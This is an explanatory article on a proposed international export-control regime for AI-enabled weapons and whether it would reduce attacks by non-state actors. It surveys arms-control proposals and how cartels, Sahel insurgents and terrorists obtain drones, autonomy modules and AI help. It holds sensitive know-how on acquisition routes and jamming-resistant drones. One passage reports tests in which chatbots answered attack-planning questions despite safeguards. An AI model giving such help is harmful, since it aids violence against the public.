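# An international control regime for AI-enabled weapons and its effect on attacks by non-state actors

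## What an international control regime for AI-enabled weapons would be

An international control regime for AI-enabled weapons is a proposed arrangement in which states would agree on a list of AI goods, software and models that can serve as weapons. Each state would then use its own laws to keep those items from terrorist groups, militias, cartels and lone attackers. No such regime exists, and according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), "no dedicated international framework exists" for AI itself. Four older regimes coordinate national export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and related goods, the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear exports, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, and the Australia Group covers goods used to make chemical and biological weapons. Some of their rules apply to parts of an AI-enabled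 weapon, but states designed all four for other technologies.

A regime succeeds if non-state actors carry out fewer AI-enabled attacks, or less harmful ones. Arms control often has other aims, such as slowing an arms race between great powers, and a regime could achieve those while leaving terrorists as well equipped as before. It could also be worth having even if it stopped no determined state, as long as it kept the better weapons out of the hands of small groups. A group that cannot get an AI-guided drone may fly an ordinary one by hand, so total attacks may fall by less than AI-enabled attacks do.

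### Basic terms

A non-state actor is an armed group, criminal organisation or individual that does not act as part of a government. A militia armed by a government still counts, and its sponsor can give it weapons that are not sold commercially.

An AI-enabled weapon uses AI to navigate, to find, select or strike a target, or to coordinate with other weapons. The category includes weapons that fall outside the "autonomous weapon systems" that diplomats discuss at the United Nations, which SIPRI (2025) defines as weapons that can select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. If a person picks the target and software only steers the drone towards it, the drone is AI-enabled but arguably not autonomous in that sense. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Finnish Institute of International Affairs, 2026) notes that lethal autonomous weapons do not always involve AI and that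 states share no common definition of them. The historian Beatrice Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* uses a broader category that also includes surveillance systems, cyber-intrusion tools and battlefield-management software. A control list that broad would require licences for a good deal of ordinary commercial software.

Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses. Nuclear technology is also dual-use, but Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) observe in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that only specialists handle its inputs, whereas ordinary people use AI and carry it on ordinary devices. A regime would try to single out weaponisable AI, meaning software, data, hardware or a model that, with little further work, can give someone an AI-enabled weapon or substantially help them cause serious harm. The second part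 of that definition covers some chatbots. SIPRI warns that certain civilian models could help malicious actors obtain the knowledge they need for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A supplier state is one whose companies make or export the restricted items. Any such regime depends mostly on supplier states, because they are the ones that can refuse sales.

### Three kinds of arms control

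Arms control agreements can restrict access to the technology behind a weapon, the weapon itself, or its use. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls the first type non-proliferation, and the standard example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A ban leaves the technology free but forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon, as with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The study classes caps on numbers, such as those in the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, as a separate type, but they can be treated here as partial bans. Limits on use let states own the weapon but restrict what they may do with it, as the 1907 Hague rule against bombing undefended cities did. Current efforts to write rules for "responsible" military AI are also of this type, but China, Israel, Russia and the United States had all refused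 to sign the latest declaration by February 2026, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

Denial is the only one of the three that acts directly on a group that signs no treaties. Bans and limits on use depend on reciprocity, in which a state holds back because it expects its enemy to respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991, which found reciprocity to be the key to compliance with the laws of war. A terrorist cell takes no part in the negotiations and has little to lose from retaliation in kind. The laws of war bind organised armed groups in principle, but Nicolini notes that these laws do not regulate weapons before the weapons spread and cannot prevent a non-state actor from acquiring one.

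Denial works by restricting sellers. The drone manufacturer, the chip distributor and the cloud company are each subject to some government's laws, and that government can fine them or jail their managers whether or not the buyer agrees. Denial also doesn't require every affected government to agree. Emery-Xu and colleagues give this as a main reason why non-proliferation regimes are easier to set up than other kinds. For example, members of the Missile Technology Control Regime restrict their exports without asking the countries that want to buy.

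A ban can still help indirectly, since nobody can steal or resell a weapon that no factory makes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, uses this argument to support a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons. He argues that guarding civilian drones is pointless if an armed group can get the finished military product from its manufacturer. His example is the Kargu, a Turkish attack drone that he says reached non-state actors in Libya in 2020. The example is weak because experts dispute whether the drone chose its own targets there, as Nicolini concedes, and because Turkey was backing the government that the UN recognised, so "non-state" fits the users loosely at best. The argument holds without this example, but a ban would need the states with the largest arms industries to sign, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes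 that states' willingness to accept even non-binding commitments has tended to fall as their capacity to deploy such weapons rises.

### Versions of the proposal

Writers who want states to deny AI weapons to dangerous groups disagree about what to withhold. Russell would control the machines rather than the software, because he assumes that once someone adapts civilian drone software for killing, copies will spread around the world and no practical measure will stop them. He therefore wants makers of civilian drones to check who their customers are and to build in hardware kill switches and geofencing (software that keeps a drone out of forbidden areas), while intelligence services watch for people who accumulate components in bulk. Russell accepts that these measures would not prevent small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons, which he thinks would differ little from the piloted drones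 that armed groups already fly. He worries more about large numbers, because autonomous drones would free a small group from needing a pilot for each one. His forecast that swarms could eventually kill millions is an extrapolation that is not based on any past attack. By his reasoning, a regime could succeed by limiting the size of attacks even if their number stayed the same.

The opposite choice is to control the software. In The National Interest's *How to Slow the Spread of Lethal AI* (2024), Anthony De Luca-Baratta and Josh Curtis propose that the United States put advanced algorithms under export control and sanction irresponsible actors, including those in allied countries. Federally funded researchers could not publish code with potential combat uses without a waiver from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control office. The controls would focus on swarm algorithms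 that can automate every step from finding a target to striking it. The policy would start nationally, but other countries could earn exemptions from the stricter rules by enforcing acceptable standards of their own. De Luca-Baratta and Curtis hope this would build momentum towards an international agreement with real enforcement. Failing that, they argue, the policy would at least slow adoption by America's adversaries and give the American military time to adapt, though this benefit concerns rival states more than terrorists. If Russell is right about code, a rule on publication can control only code that has not yet been released.

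Two other proposals would extend existing regimes to cover AI, though neither addresses drones. *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, proposes that the Australia Group cover language models and other AI tools that could help build chemical and biological weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* proposes that the Wassenaar Arrangement cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, where a user could adapt them to help with proliferation.

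The most detailed non-proliferation plan concerns the largest AI models. Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reason that the threat of sabotage can restrain what rival powers intend, but that terrorists are too unpredictable to deter, so states have to limit what terrorists are able to do. They propose three layers:

- "Compute security" means knowing where every high-end AI chip is, through licences, reports of each resale and inspections in person.
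- "Information security" means protecting the trained parameters of advanced models from theft.
- "AI security" means safeguards by which AI companies detect and refuse malicious requests, much as firms that synthesise DNA screen their orders for known pathogens.

They are concerned about engineered diseases and attacks on critical infrastructure, and their "rogue actors" include small pariah states as well as terrorist groups. The first layer offers little protection against drones. Russell's converted quadcopter can run on a light onboard processor because, as Lamberth and Scharre explain, training a large model takes enormous computing power but running a finished one generally takes much less.

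*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) reports that AI non-proliferation efforts still usually targeted chips in mid-2026, and discusses extending them to algorithms and training data. According to the paper, the closest precedent for joint controls on a category of software is the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 entry on "intrusion software", meaning tools for breaking into computers.

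The proposals also differ over who would have to agree. Nicolini, in an undated study that cites an interview from 2025, would go through the UN Security Council, whose Resolution 1540 of 2004 already obliges every member state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Nicolini thinks the existing text can't be interpreted to cover AI. The resolution covers "means of delivery", but AI improves a delivery system without being one, and states have always understood "related materials" as things like precursor chemicals, toxins and specialised equipment. The Council could amend the resolution, which would reuse duties that governments know but would probably meet resistance from technologically advanced states. Or it could pass a new one, which would fit the technology better but might take years to negotiate. The advantage of either option is that the obligation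 would fall on every UN member, not only on a group of exporting states.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call such a club "NPT+". It combines a non-proliferation regime that confines a technology to a few powers, norms for how those powers use it, and economic compensation for everyone else. They consider it the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for powerful military technologies, partly because it preserves the great powers' lead and so gives them a reason to join. However, it would divide the world into states that have the technology and states that don't, and its members may weaken the rules by selling to excluded buyers or ignoring violations by friendly states. NPT+ is mainly meant to keep technology from other states, but it also bears on non-state actors if AI makes possible weapons of mass destruction against which no defence exists. Restricting such weapons to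 a few powers would then be imperative, especially if small groups or individuals could use them.

Another of their conditions for tolerable non-proliferation is that people can benefit from a technology without possessing it. Large models meet this condition much better than drones do. A company can let anyone query a language model over the internet while keeping the parameters on its own servers, but a farmer who wants to survey a field needs the drone itself.

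The smallest proposed starting group is the United States and China. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) called on the two countries' presidents to open talks. A joint advisory group of scientists would follow, and later there would be formal negotiations among the countries with advanced AI programmes and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kissinger and Allison draw on the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow each secured its own arsenal and described its methods to its rival, because each stood to suffer if terrorists or rogue actors in the other country got hold of a nuclear weapon. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because private companies lead in AI, inspectors cannot count software as they count warheads, and the technology moves too fast for decades of bargaining. They give the two rivals a reason to cooperate but do not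 specify which items they would control. The Strategist doubted even the opening talks, since Washington would be asking Beijing for help with non-proliferation while running chip controls aimed at China.

### The opening disagreement

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early survey of how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI, describes arms control discussions and the development of norms as critical but "unlikely to stop motivated non-state actors from conducting attacks". This judgement is often cited against arms control as an answer to terrorism, but it is easy to read too broadly. It closes a passage on the UN talks about autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy and the Red Cross's position, all of which concern bans and limits on use.

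The same chapter considers denial more promising. It notes that one company, DJI, then held about 70% of the consumer drone market, which made drone hardware easier to govern than AI software. Minimum standards against tampering could make an attack require more skill or money, and shops could restrict sales of potentially lethal drones roughly as they do with guns. An attacker also needs a payload, and developed countries already control explosives reasonably well. The survey adds that the market might spread across more companies, which would make intervening in the supply chain less useful. It considers code harder to control. Efforts that rely only on limiting its spread are "unlikely to succeed fully", because compliance will be imperfect and well-resourced actors can steal what they want. The survey expects that a mix of measures could reduce the risk from less capable attackers, but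 it does not estimate by how much.

Drawing on the history of treaties, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that a ban on all military AI is "likely infeasible". They think controls on specific uses may work where states do not value the weapon too highly, the rule is clear, others can check compliance and few countries need to agree. One option they raise in the 2023 version is to ban all small armed drones, with or without AI, because an inspector can see a drone's size and payload but not its software. This narrow control on armies would shrink the military stock from which weapons leak, but it would not affect hobby drones that people convert into weapons.

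Lamberth and Scharre think a regime to "bottle up" AI is unlikely to succeed because the technology is too diffuse. They make an exception for high-end chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of them, so a regime that let some through could still keep a forbidden buyer from assembling enough. But chip controls can keep a model from that buyer only until someone publishes or steals it. Open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared within 14 and 15 months respectively, and Meta's LLaMA leaked despite the company's attempt to restrict access. Lamberth and Scharre therefore want export controls on certain trained models as well.

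Although they reach different conclusions, the optimists and the sceptics both trust controls on physical goods more than controls on code, and both expect partial results at best. The cases differ in scarcity, because few organisations can gather the chips to train a leading model, whereas drones are consumer goods. Whether a concentrated industry could police its own customers, as was hoped in 2018, depends on where armed groups get their drones and software.

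## How armed groups obtain and use drones and AI

Armed groups that attack from the air mostly use commercial drones that a person steers remotely. They use AI mainly to make propaganda and, increasingly since 2025, to help plan attacks with ordinary weapons. As of late 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a non-state actor has used a weapon that picks its own targets. A control regime would therefore be trying to prevent attacks that mostly haven't happened yet. The best guide to how groups would obtain AI-enabled drones is how they obtained piloted ones.

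### Piloted drones

The widest count of armed groups using drones comes from ACLED, a non-profit that catalogues political violence around the world. Its report *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) found that 469 non-state groups, including insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels, had attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Because the count includes groups that attacked only once, it doesn't measure how much any group relies on drones. More than 90% of the attacks take place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (2025) by Horsey, Ellis and colleagues.

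The best-known figures are from Mexico, but they are uncertain. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. The figure of 260 comes from an August 2023 Mexican army report that covered the first seven and a half months of the year, according to ABC News' *Mexican army acknowledges some of its soldiers have been killed*. It is also unclear what the army counted. CBS News' *Drug cartels are sharply increasing use of bomb-dropping drones* (2023) called them incidents, but AP's *Mexican army says drug cartels are increasing their use of roadside bombs* (2023) reported that the army had found 260 drone-carried bombs among 556 explosive devices of all kinds. One attack can drop several bombs, and a bomb that soldiers find may never have exploded. ABC News notes that 260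 may be an underestimate, since residents of parts of Michoacán describe near-daily attacks.

A count from public reports is far lower. NCITE, a terrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, used ACLED's data and found 221 weaponised drone incidents in Mexico from 2021 to 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026). Only 27 of them were fatal, killing 77 people in total. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel accounted for 42 incidents, and 136 had no identified perpetrator. Part of the gap is probably because ACLED records events rather than individual strikes, and can classify a gun battle that includes a drone strike simply as a battle.

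In September 2026, Semanario ZETA's *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (2026) reported more than 1,000 drone attacks in Mexico since 2020. But the newspaper combined army records with data from ACLED and consultancies, and it gave the number of lethal incidents as 221, which is NCITE's figure for all incidents. Nobody has published a reliable trend for 2026. Mexico's defence secretary, Ricardo Trevilla Trejo, said in October that attacks had fallen considerably, but he gave no numbers, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Defensa reconoce amenaza nacional por ataques con drones* (2026).

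Drone attacks in Colombia increased from 2024 to 2025, though counts differ. The Guardian reports 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded none in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025.

*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) analyses 245 drone incidents in seven countries in and around the Sahel between September 2023 and early July 2026. This count is hard to reconcile with the magazine ADF's figure of nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks in all of Africa in 2025, almost triple the 2024 figure. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, carries out the most strikes, mainly by dropping improvised bombs from reusable drones. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali, strikes less often but more precisely, using first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot watching live video steers directly into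 the target.

### Weapons that pick their own targets

In March 2026 the FLA sent about 25 drones, flown by 18 pilots, in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. Observers called the attack the region's first non-state swarm. Lyammouri and Milnes also use the word "swarm", but they note that the attack does not meet the definitions of NATO or the US Department of Homeland Security, which require drones to be autonomous and communicate with each other in flight. A Russian air defence system reportedly shot down 12 of the drones, and satellite images taken the next day showed no major damage.

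The same study describes FLA footage in which operators adjust a "lock" after a first hit so they can strike a target again as it moves for cover. If the lock is software that follows the target, these drones already count as AI-enabled weapons. But Lyammouri and Milnes treat the footage as evidence of the operators' skill and do not identify any software.

Armies are ahead of armed groups in using AI with drones. By 2025, Ukrainian units had AI software that let one operator designate a target and a group of drones coordinate the strike. But Kempkey and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that nobody had yet observed a swarm select and attack targets in combat without human input. They also found that so far only human skill, not AI capabilities, had passed from war zones to non-state groups. The closest to a counterexample is the disputed Kargu episode in Libya.

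Armed groups have been slower to use autonomous weapons than some analysts expected. In *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones*, Ware (2019) argued that terrorists could realistically obtain such weapons by developing them, buying them or benefiting from leaks. He cited a January 2018 attack in which Syrian rebels flew 13 home-made drones at Russian bases. Those drones followed preprogrammed GPS routes to a fixed target, so they needed no pilot but did not choose their own targets. Seven years after his forecast, none of the three channels has led to a confirmed autonomous attack.

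The record could be missing cases in which armed groups used an autonomy module, a small computer that lets a drone navigate or follow a target without a pilot. A drone that flies the last stretch to its target under software control looks much like a piloted one from the ground, and analysts of the Sahel, who work largely from video clips, social media and press reports, might not be able to tell the difference.

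A simpler explanation is that most groups haven't needed autonomy. It helps most when a defender jams the radio link between pilot and drone, and defenders in the Sahel used any counter-drone equipment in only 10 of the 245 incidents. Groups that do face jamming can instead use drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which need no AI and have no radio link to jam. The FLA reportedly has such drones, and the Jalisco cartel has experimented with them. A regime that blocked every autonomy module would not stop groups from switching to them. As governments buy more jammers, demand for both autonomy and fibre-optic drones will probably grow.

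### AI in planning attacks

Several attackers in 2025 used AI during their preparations. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) collects the cases, which include the Cybertruck bombing in Las Vegas, the truck attack in New Orleans and the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs. Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* also reports attacks and foiled plots in Canada, Israel and Finland, among other countries.

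Such a list can overstate AI's role in attacks, because attackers use popular products just as everyone else does and some entries involve AI only loosely. Broekaert and Clarke describe, for instance, how the New Orleans attacker used smart glasses to scout the French Quarter and then drove an electric truck into the crowd. Kempkey and colleagues, who draw on Broekaert and Webber's cases, found limited evidence that AI improved the outcome of any attack beyond what older methods would have achieved. They also cite the researcher David Wells, who concluded in September 2025 that terrorists' adoption of generative AI "has remained largely ad hoc and experimental". Wells found no public case in which it had given attackers a capability they would have struggled to get elsewhere.

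Evidence from 2026 has not overturned his conclusion. In May, India's National Investigation Agency filed charges over the Delhi bombing of November 2025. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, the charge sheet reportedly describes how the main suspect used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about building an explosive device. This is about as direct as public evidence gets, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot mattered, because nobody knows how far the suspect would have got with YouTube alone. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published in the journal CTC Sentinel, also in May, found that generative AI makes propaganda and research faster but offers little that is new. CSIS expects low-level attackers to become modestly more competent. Over a large number of attempts, even a modest improvement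 could lead to more deaths.

In criminal hacking, by contrast, AI can carry out much of the attack itself. Kempkey and colleagues, citing the US Congressional Research Service, report that AI agents can find vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them and carry out intrusions with minimal human help. The CTC Sentinel article ranks cyberattacks by hostile states and organised criminals as potentially far more serious than AI-enabled terrorism, but says that AI had not significantly disrupted cybercrime by May 2026. That judgement may already be out of date, because the technology is changing quickly. Criminal hackers have a financial incentive that most terrorists lack, since the money from one successful intrusion can fund the next.

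Evidence that AI could help people carry out biological attacks so far comes from tests, not actual attacks, and the more recent findings are more worrying. A 2024 study at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that access to a language model gave teams no statistically significant advantage in planning a biological attack. In December 2025, another RAND study concluded that contemporary models can successfully guide users through technical processes involved in developing biological weapons. Kempkey and colleagues caution that the two studies used different methods and measured different outcomes, so their results don't establish a trend. The first study also tested models that are now well out of date.

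*The dilemma of dual-use AI* (The Ploughshares Monitor, 2023) describes an experiment in which a drug-discovery model proposed 40,000 possible toxic chemical agents in six hours. To use one as a weapon, someone would still have to make it and deliver it.

### Acquisition routes

Retail purchase is the cheapest way to get a drone. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones now and in the future* reports that in October 2025 the Jalisco cartel flew an off-the-shelf model with a crude explosive into the heavily guarded compound of the state prosecutor's office in Tijuana, killing no one. An FPV drone costs several hundred dollars, and a person buying one for an attack looks like any other hobbyist, so a control regime is unlikely to stop an individual sale. It is more likely to stop a manufacturer's shipment to a distributor or sales to a repeat customer. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone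 Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026) reports that NCITE is looking for points where supply could be interrupted, because cartels treat drones as commodities and depend on commercial markets and logistics to replace them.

Larger drones would be easier to control than hobby quadcopters because they have far fewer buyers, and a supplier state could plausibly check each buyer. In February 2025, the FLA attacked Tessalit airport with a larger drone, a modified FlyDragon FDG410, which is a Chinese-made surveillance model that can carry up to ten kilograms.

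Some armed groups get their drones from governments. The Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, get theirs through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, ACLED says in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, a figure that covers strikes by both sides. An export licence cannot stop a government that wants to arm a group it supports, but a control regime can restrict the earlier sale to that government. The supplier state can forbid re-export and refuse further orders if the drones reach an armed group anyway, though it must be willing to risk its relationship with a valuable customer.

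State support can also matter less than it appears to. Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group in Syria, but Kempkey and colleagues note that this aid played only a modest role because the group had been making its own drones since 2019. CSIS argues that state patrons also have reasons to limit their support, since they prefer deniable, limited operations and may fear that a client with advanced AI will develop capabilities they did not foresee. This restraint is less effective when the patron is itself an armed group, such as the Houthis in Yemen, who operate outside export licensing. Al-Shabaab and Islamic State Somalia are both working with the Houthis to develop drones, according to ADF.

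Armed groups can also capture drone equipment in battle, which leaves no sale for a control regime to block. In April 2026, during a joint offensive with JNIM, the FLA temporarily seized an intact ground control station for the Bayraktar TB2, a large Turkish armed drone, at Kidal in northern Mali. The FLA had hit drone infrastructure at the same site the previous October, when the only visible protection was a fence. A control station is of limited use without the aircraft, but the episode shows how equipment bought by a state can end up with its enemies. The regime can act only before export, when the supplier state can demand better guarding or technical locks that make captured equipment useless. Locks would not prevent copying. The United States reverse-engineered an Iranian Shahed drone for its own forces, and Kempkey and colleagues report warnings that Iran could do the same with captured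 American drones and pass the improvements to the Houthis or Hezbollah.

Volunteers can also bring home skills from a war. According to the Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2026), Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating in July 2025 whether Latin Americans with cartel ties had joined the country's International Legion to learn FPV flying, after a warning from Mexico's intelligence service. These are only suspicions, and Kempkey and colleagues point out that the rise in cartel attacks came first. Training is a form of intangible transfer, and some governments could require a company to have a licence to teach foreigners. A recruit who enlists in an army is not a company's customer, so the practical check is the army's own vetting. Skills also spread without anyone's approval, and Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the delay before a second group adopts a new technique has shrunk to as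 little as two months.

When armed groups assemble their own drones, a control regime has to address parts as well as finished drones. In October 2026 Trevilla Trejo announced that Mexican authorities had seized material for assembling drones in Sinaloa. The material included no devices for releasing explosives, and the government could not identify its owner, which illustrates how innocent such a stockpile looks. The workshops can be quite capable. ABC News reports that Mexican authorities once found a machine shop that made metal casings for drone bombs. A regime could license the sale of components, but licensing motors or batteries would achieve little because they go into many other products. Licensing the autonomy module is more promising as long as few companies make it.

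Software is even harder to control. On 26 May 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 text-generation models that anyone could download, by CSIS's count. The CSIS brief warns that many independent developers have had little incentive to build in safeguards. In 2023, The Ploughshares Monitor offered the reassurance that armed groups would struggle to get the hardware for advanced models, but that argument is weaker now that capable models run on modest computers.

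Extremists' documented use of AI is mostly for propaganda. Islamic State's Khorasan branch has reportedly run AI courses for its media arm since 2023 and made deepfake news bulletins. No group is publicly known to have carried out an attack with a downloaded model. The step a control regime could regulate is the upload, when a developer chooses to publish a model and a website operator chooses to host it.

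Access to commercial AI models gives a control regime its best opportunity to intervene, because customers rely on the company each time they use a model. According to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, anyone can use models that outperform almost every human programmer for a few hundred dollars. However, the company can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the account. The Delhi charge sheet suggests that such use can also become evidence, although in that case only after people had died.

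The safeguards have not always worked. Kempkey and colleagues cite tests from the summer of 2023 in which researchers sent 2,250 prompts to five AI platforms and got relevant answers to questions about attack planning 30% of the time. Tricks to bypass the safeguards barely raised the overall success rate, which suggests that the models often failed to recognise plainly worded harmful requests. Those models are long obsolete, so the figure does not show how often current models refuse.

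### What still holds attackers back

The practical limits are clearest in the Sahel, where armed groups have demonstrated advanced drone tactics but rarely use them. The FLA released footage of only four drone strikes during the entire Kidal offensive. Lyammouri and Milnes conclude that the main constraint is probably the number of drones the groups have, not their ability to use them. JNIM's preference for reusable drones is consistent with this explanation. Ukraine produced an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, and an armed group could approach such volumes only by mobilising an industry or finding a state sponsor.

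The 18 pilots in the Gao attack needed about 8,600 hours of training, wore out about 180 practice drones and were supported by a wider team of roughly 54 people, according to an estimate based on Ukrainian training data adjusted for local conditions. These figures come from a model, and the real numbers could differ a good deal. If the estimates are even roughly right, the FLA used up seven times as many drones in practice as it flew in the attack.

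AI software that replaces pilots could help even a group that is short of drones if most of its losses come from training, because software that makes a beginner competent would save drones as well as time. Controls on large purchases of ordinary drones could limit AI-enabled attacks even if the software leaked, because each attack would still use up drones that the group has to replace.

Organisational limits and the need for testing also slow adoption. CSIS describes most terrorist groups as technologically conservative. Their members are rarely engineers, money is short, and a new device that fails wastes effort and damages the group's reputation. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, largely because they work. Groups usually innovate by adopting technology that is already on the market or that an army has proved in combat. Even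 groups that never send anyone to Ukraine can therefore learn from the war there which AI systems are worth having.

The need for secrecy makes all of this harder. A group has to test a new weapon before relying on it, and testing involves more people and purchases and gives informants and surveillance drones more chances to notice. Militias that hold territory in northern Mali can practise fairly openly, but a cell in a European city can't, which is one reason to expect AI-enabled drones to appear first in civil wars. Kempkey and colleagues point out that chatbots reduce the risk during planning, because a plotter can ask follow-up questions without confiding in another person. Chatbots don't supply materials or get a device past a guard.

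These obstacles are much greater for chemical and biological weapons. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has never demonstrated a serious operational capability, according to the CTC Sentinel article. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had many scientists and engineers but achieved only limited weaponisation. Laboratory work depends on practical knowledge that people mostly gain by doing it. Some models now outperform experts at troubleshooting procedures, but someone still has to obtain the materials and do the work undetected.

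Motive is the barrier a control regime can least affect. Groups with a political cause usually depend on a population for recruits and money, and indiscriminate killing can turn that population against them. CSIS argues that even Islamic State would not want a weapon that killed large numbers of its own supporters. The exceptions are cults and what the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who want mass casualties for their own sake. Most are individuals or small groups without the money, staff or discipline for a sophisticated attack. AI that could do the work of an organisation would therefore help them more than it would help established organisations such as Hezbollah or the Jalisco cartel.

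## What the regime would restrict

Under a control regime, customs officers can stop a shipment only if it contains something on the control list, the agreed list of items that nobody may export without a licence. The list is the hardest part of the regime to draft, because AI-enabled weapons consist mostly of ordinary products. The camera, chip and tracking software that let a drone film a cyclist could also let it chase a lorry, and farm drones use much the same parts to find diseased plants. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that AI has no software or hardware elements of its own, so a government can't restrict AI's components without also restricting ordinary computing.

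Drafters can describe an item by its measurable properties, by its purpose or by what it does in a test. Drone controls mostly use measurable properties such as range, and proposals for AI add the speed of a chip or the amount of computation that went into a model. These hardware thresholds are fairly easy to check. A purpose test depends on what the maker designed the item for, and export law already contains one. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, software needs a licence if its maker "specially designed or modified" it for a listed item, and technical information needs one if it is "required" for the performance that the list controls. States interpret these phrases differently, and they generally exempt anything in the public domain. A capability test measures what the item can do, regardless of the maker's intentions.

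### Finished weapons and autonomy modules

Complete AI-enabled weapons are the easiest items to put on a control list, because governments already license exports of armed drones, nearly every lawful buyer is another government, and civilians would lose nothing from the restriction. Arms companies in a growing number of countries supply these weapons. However, most armed groups do without them by converting commercial drones.

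A manufacturer can also assemble such a weapon quickly from existing parts. DroneXL (2026) reports that two Ukrainian companies, The Fourth Law and TAF Industries, needed only months to combine a mass-produced FPV drone with an autonomy module. The resulting Kolibri 10 Advance has a range of about 40 kilometres and finishes its attack run without a pilot. A control list that covered only the finished product would miss the module that made the drone an AI-enabled weapon.

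The TFL-1 module costs between $50 and $100, less than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone, according to RBC-Ukraine. The Swiss-American company Auterion also supplies a module, which guides a drone through the last stretch of its flight. In July 2026 Auterion and the Ukrainian drone maker SkyFall began delivering 50,000 drones equipped with it, Janes reports. Russia is also fielding drones with partly autonomous navigation. There are therefore still few enough producers for licensing, but some are in countries at war with each other, which would be unlikely to share a list.

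The number of drones being made is a bigger problem. Ukrainian manufacturers build tens of thousands of drones with The Fourth Law's modules every month. If one in a thousand of the Auterion drones went missing, someone would have 50 of them, twice as many as the FLA flew against Gao airport. A regime would have to regulate how stock is guarded and accounted for, as well as exports. It could also require technical locks. RBC-Ukraine reports that the TFL-1 works only with Ukrainian systems, so Russian forces that capture one can't use it on their own drones.

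Most armed groups don't need a module yet, since few of their enemies jam radio links. Those that want one could try running software on a general-purpose board instead, and the low price of the TFL-1 suggests that its hardware is fairly ordinary. The effect on civilian products depends on how the control is worded. In 2022, Russell observed that commercial drones could already lock on to specific people, so an entry for any device that follows a moving object would cover a large part of the market for film and sports drones. China has used a different criterion. Since 18 November 2026 its exporters have needed a licence for autopilots described in Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) as "specially designed for unmanned aircraft". This criterion applies regardless of the autopilot's capability, so it covers crop-spraying drones as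 well as strike drones unless the detailed specifications separate them.

### Drones, parts and onboard computers

Ordinary drones are what armed groups need most, and DJI has held more than two-thirds of the global drone market in recent years, according to New Vision's *China tightens export controls on dual-use drones* (2026). A share close to that made drone hardware look possible to regulate in 2018. Buyers turned away by DJI could still find another brand or build drones from parts, though probably not as cheaply or in the same numbers.

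US and Chinese export controls both sort civilian drones mainly by how long they can fly. A January 2026 US rule (Federal Register, 2026) covers drones that can fly under control beyond the operator's sight and stay up for at least an hour. It also covers those that can stay up for between 30 minutes and an hour if they can take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour (25 knots). China uses the same 30-minute and wind thresholds but requires a full export licence only for drones that can fly for at least three hours (Chen, 2026). For drones that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours, the exporter files some information and obtains a certificate before each shipment.

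Flight time has little to do with AI. A drone that stays up for 25 minutes avoids both endurance rules, however well it recognises people, and small FPV drones often fly for less than that. But flight time is easy to measure, and a rule based on it works better for larger models, such as the FlyDragon that the FLA used at Tessalit, than for small ones.

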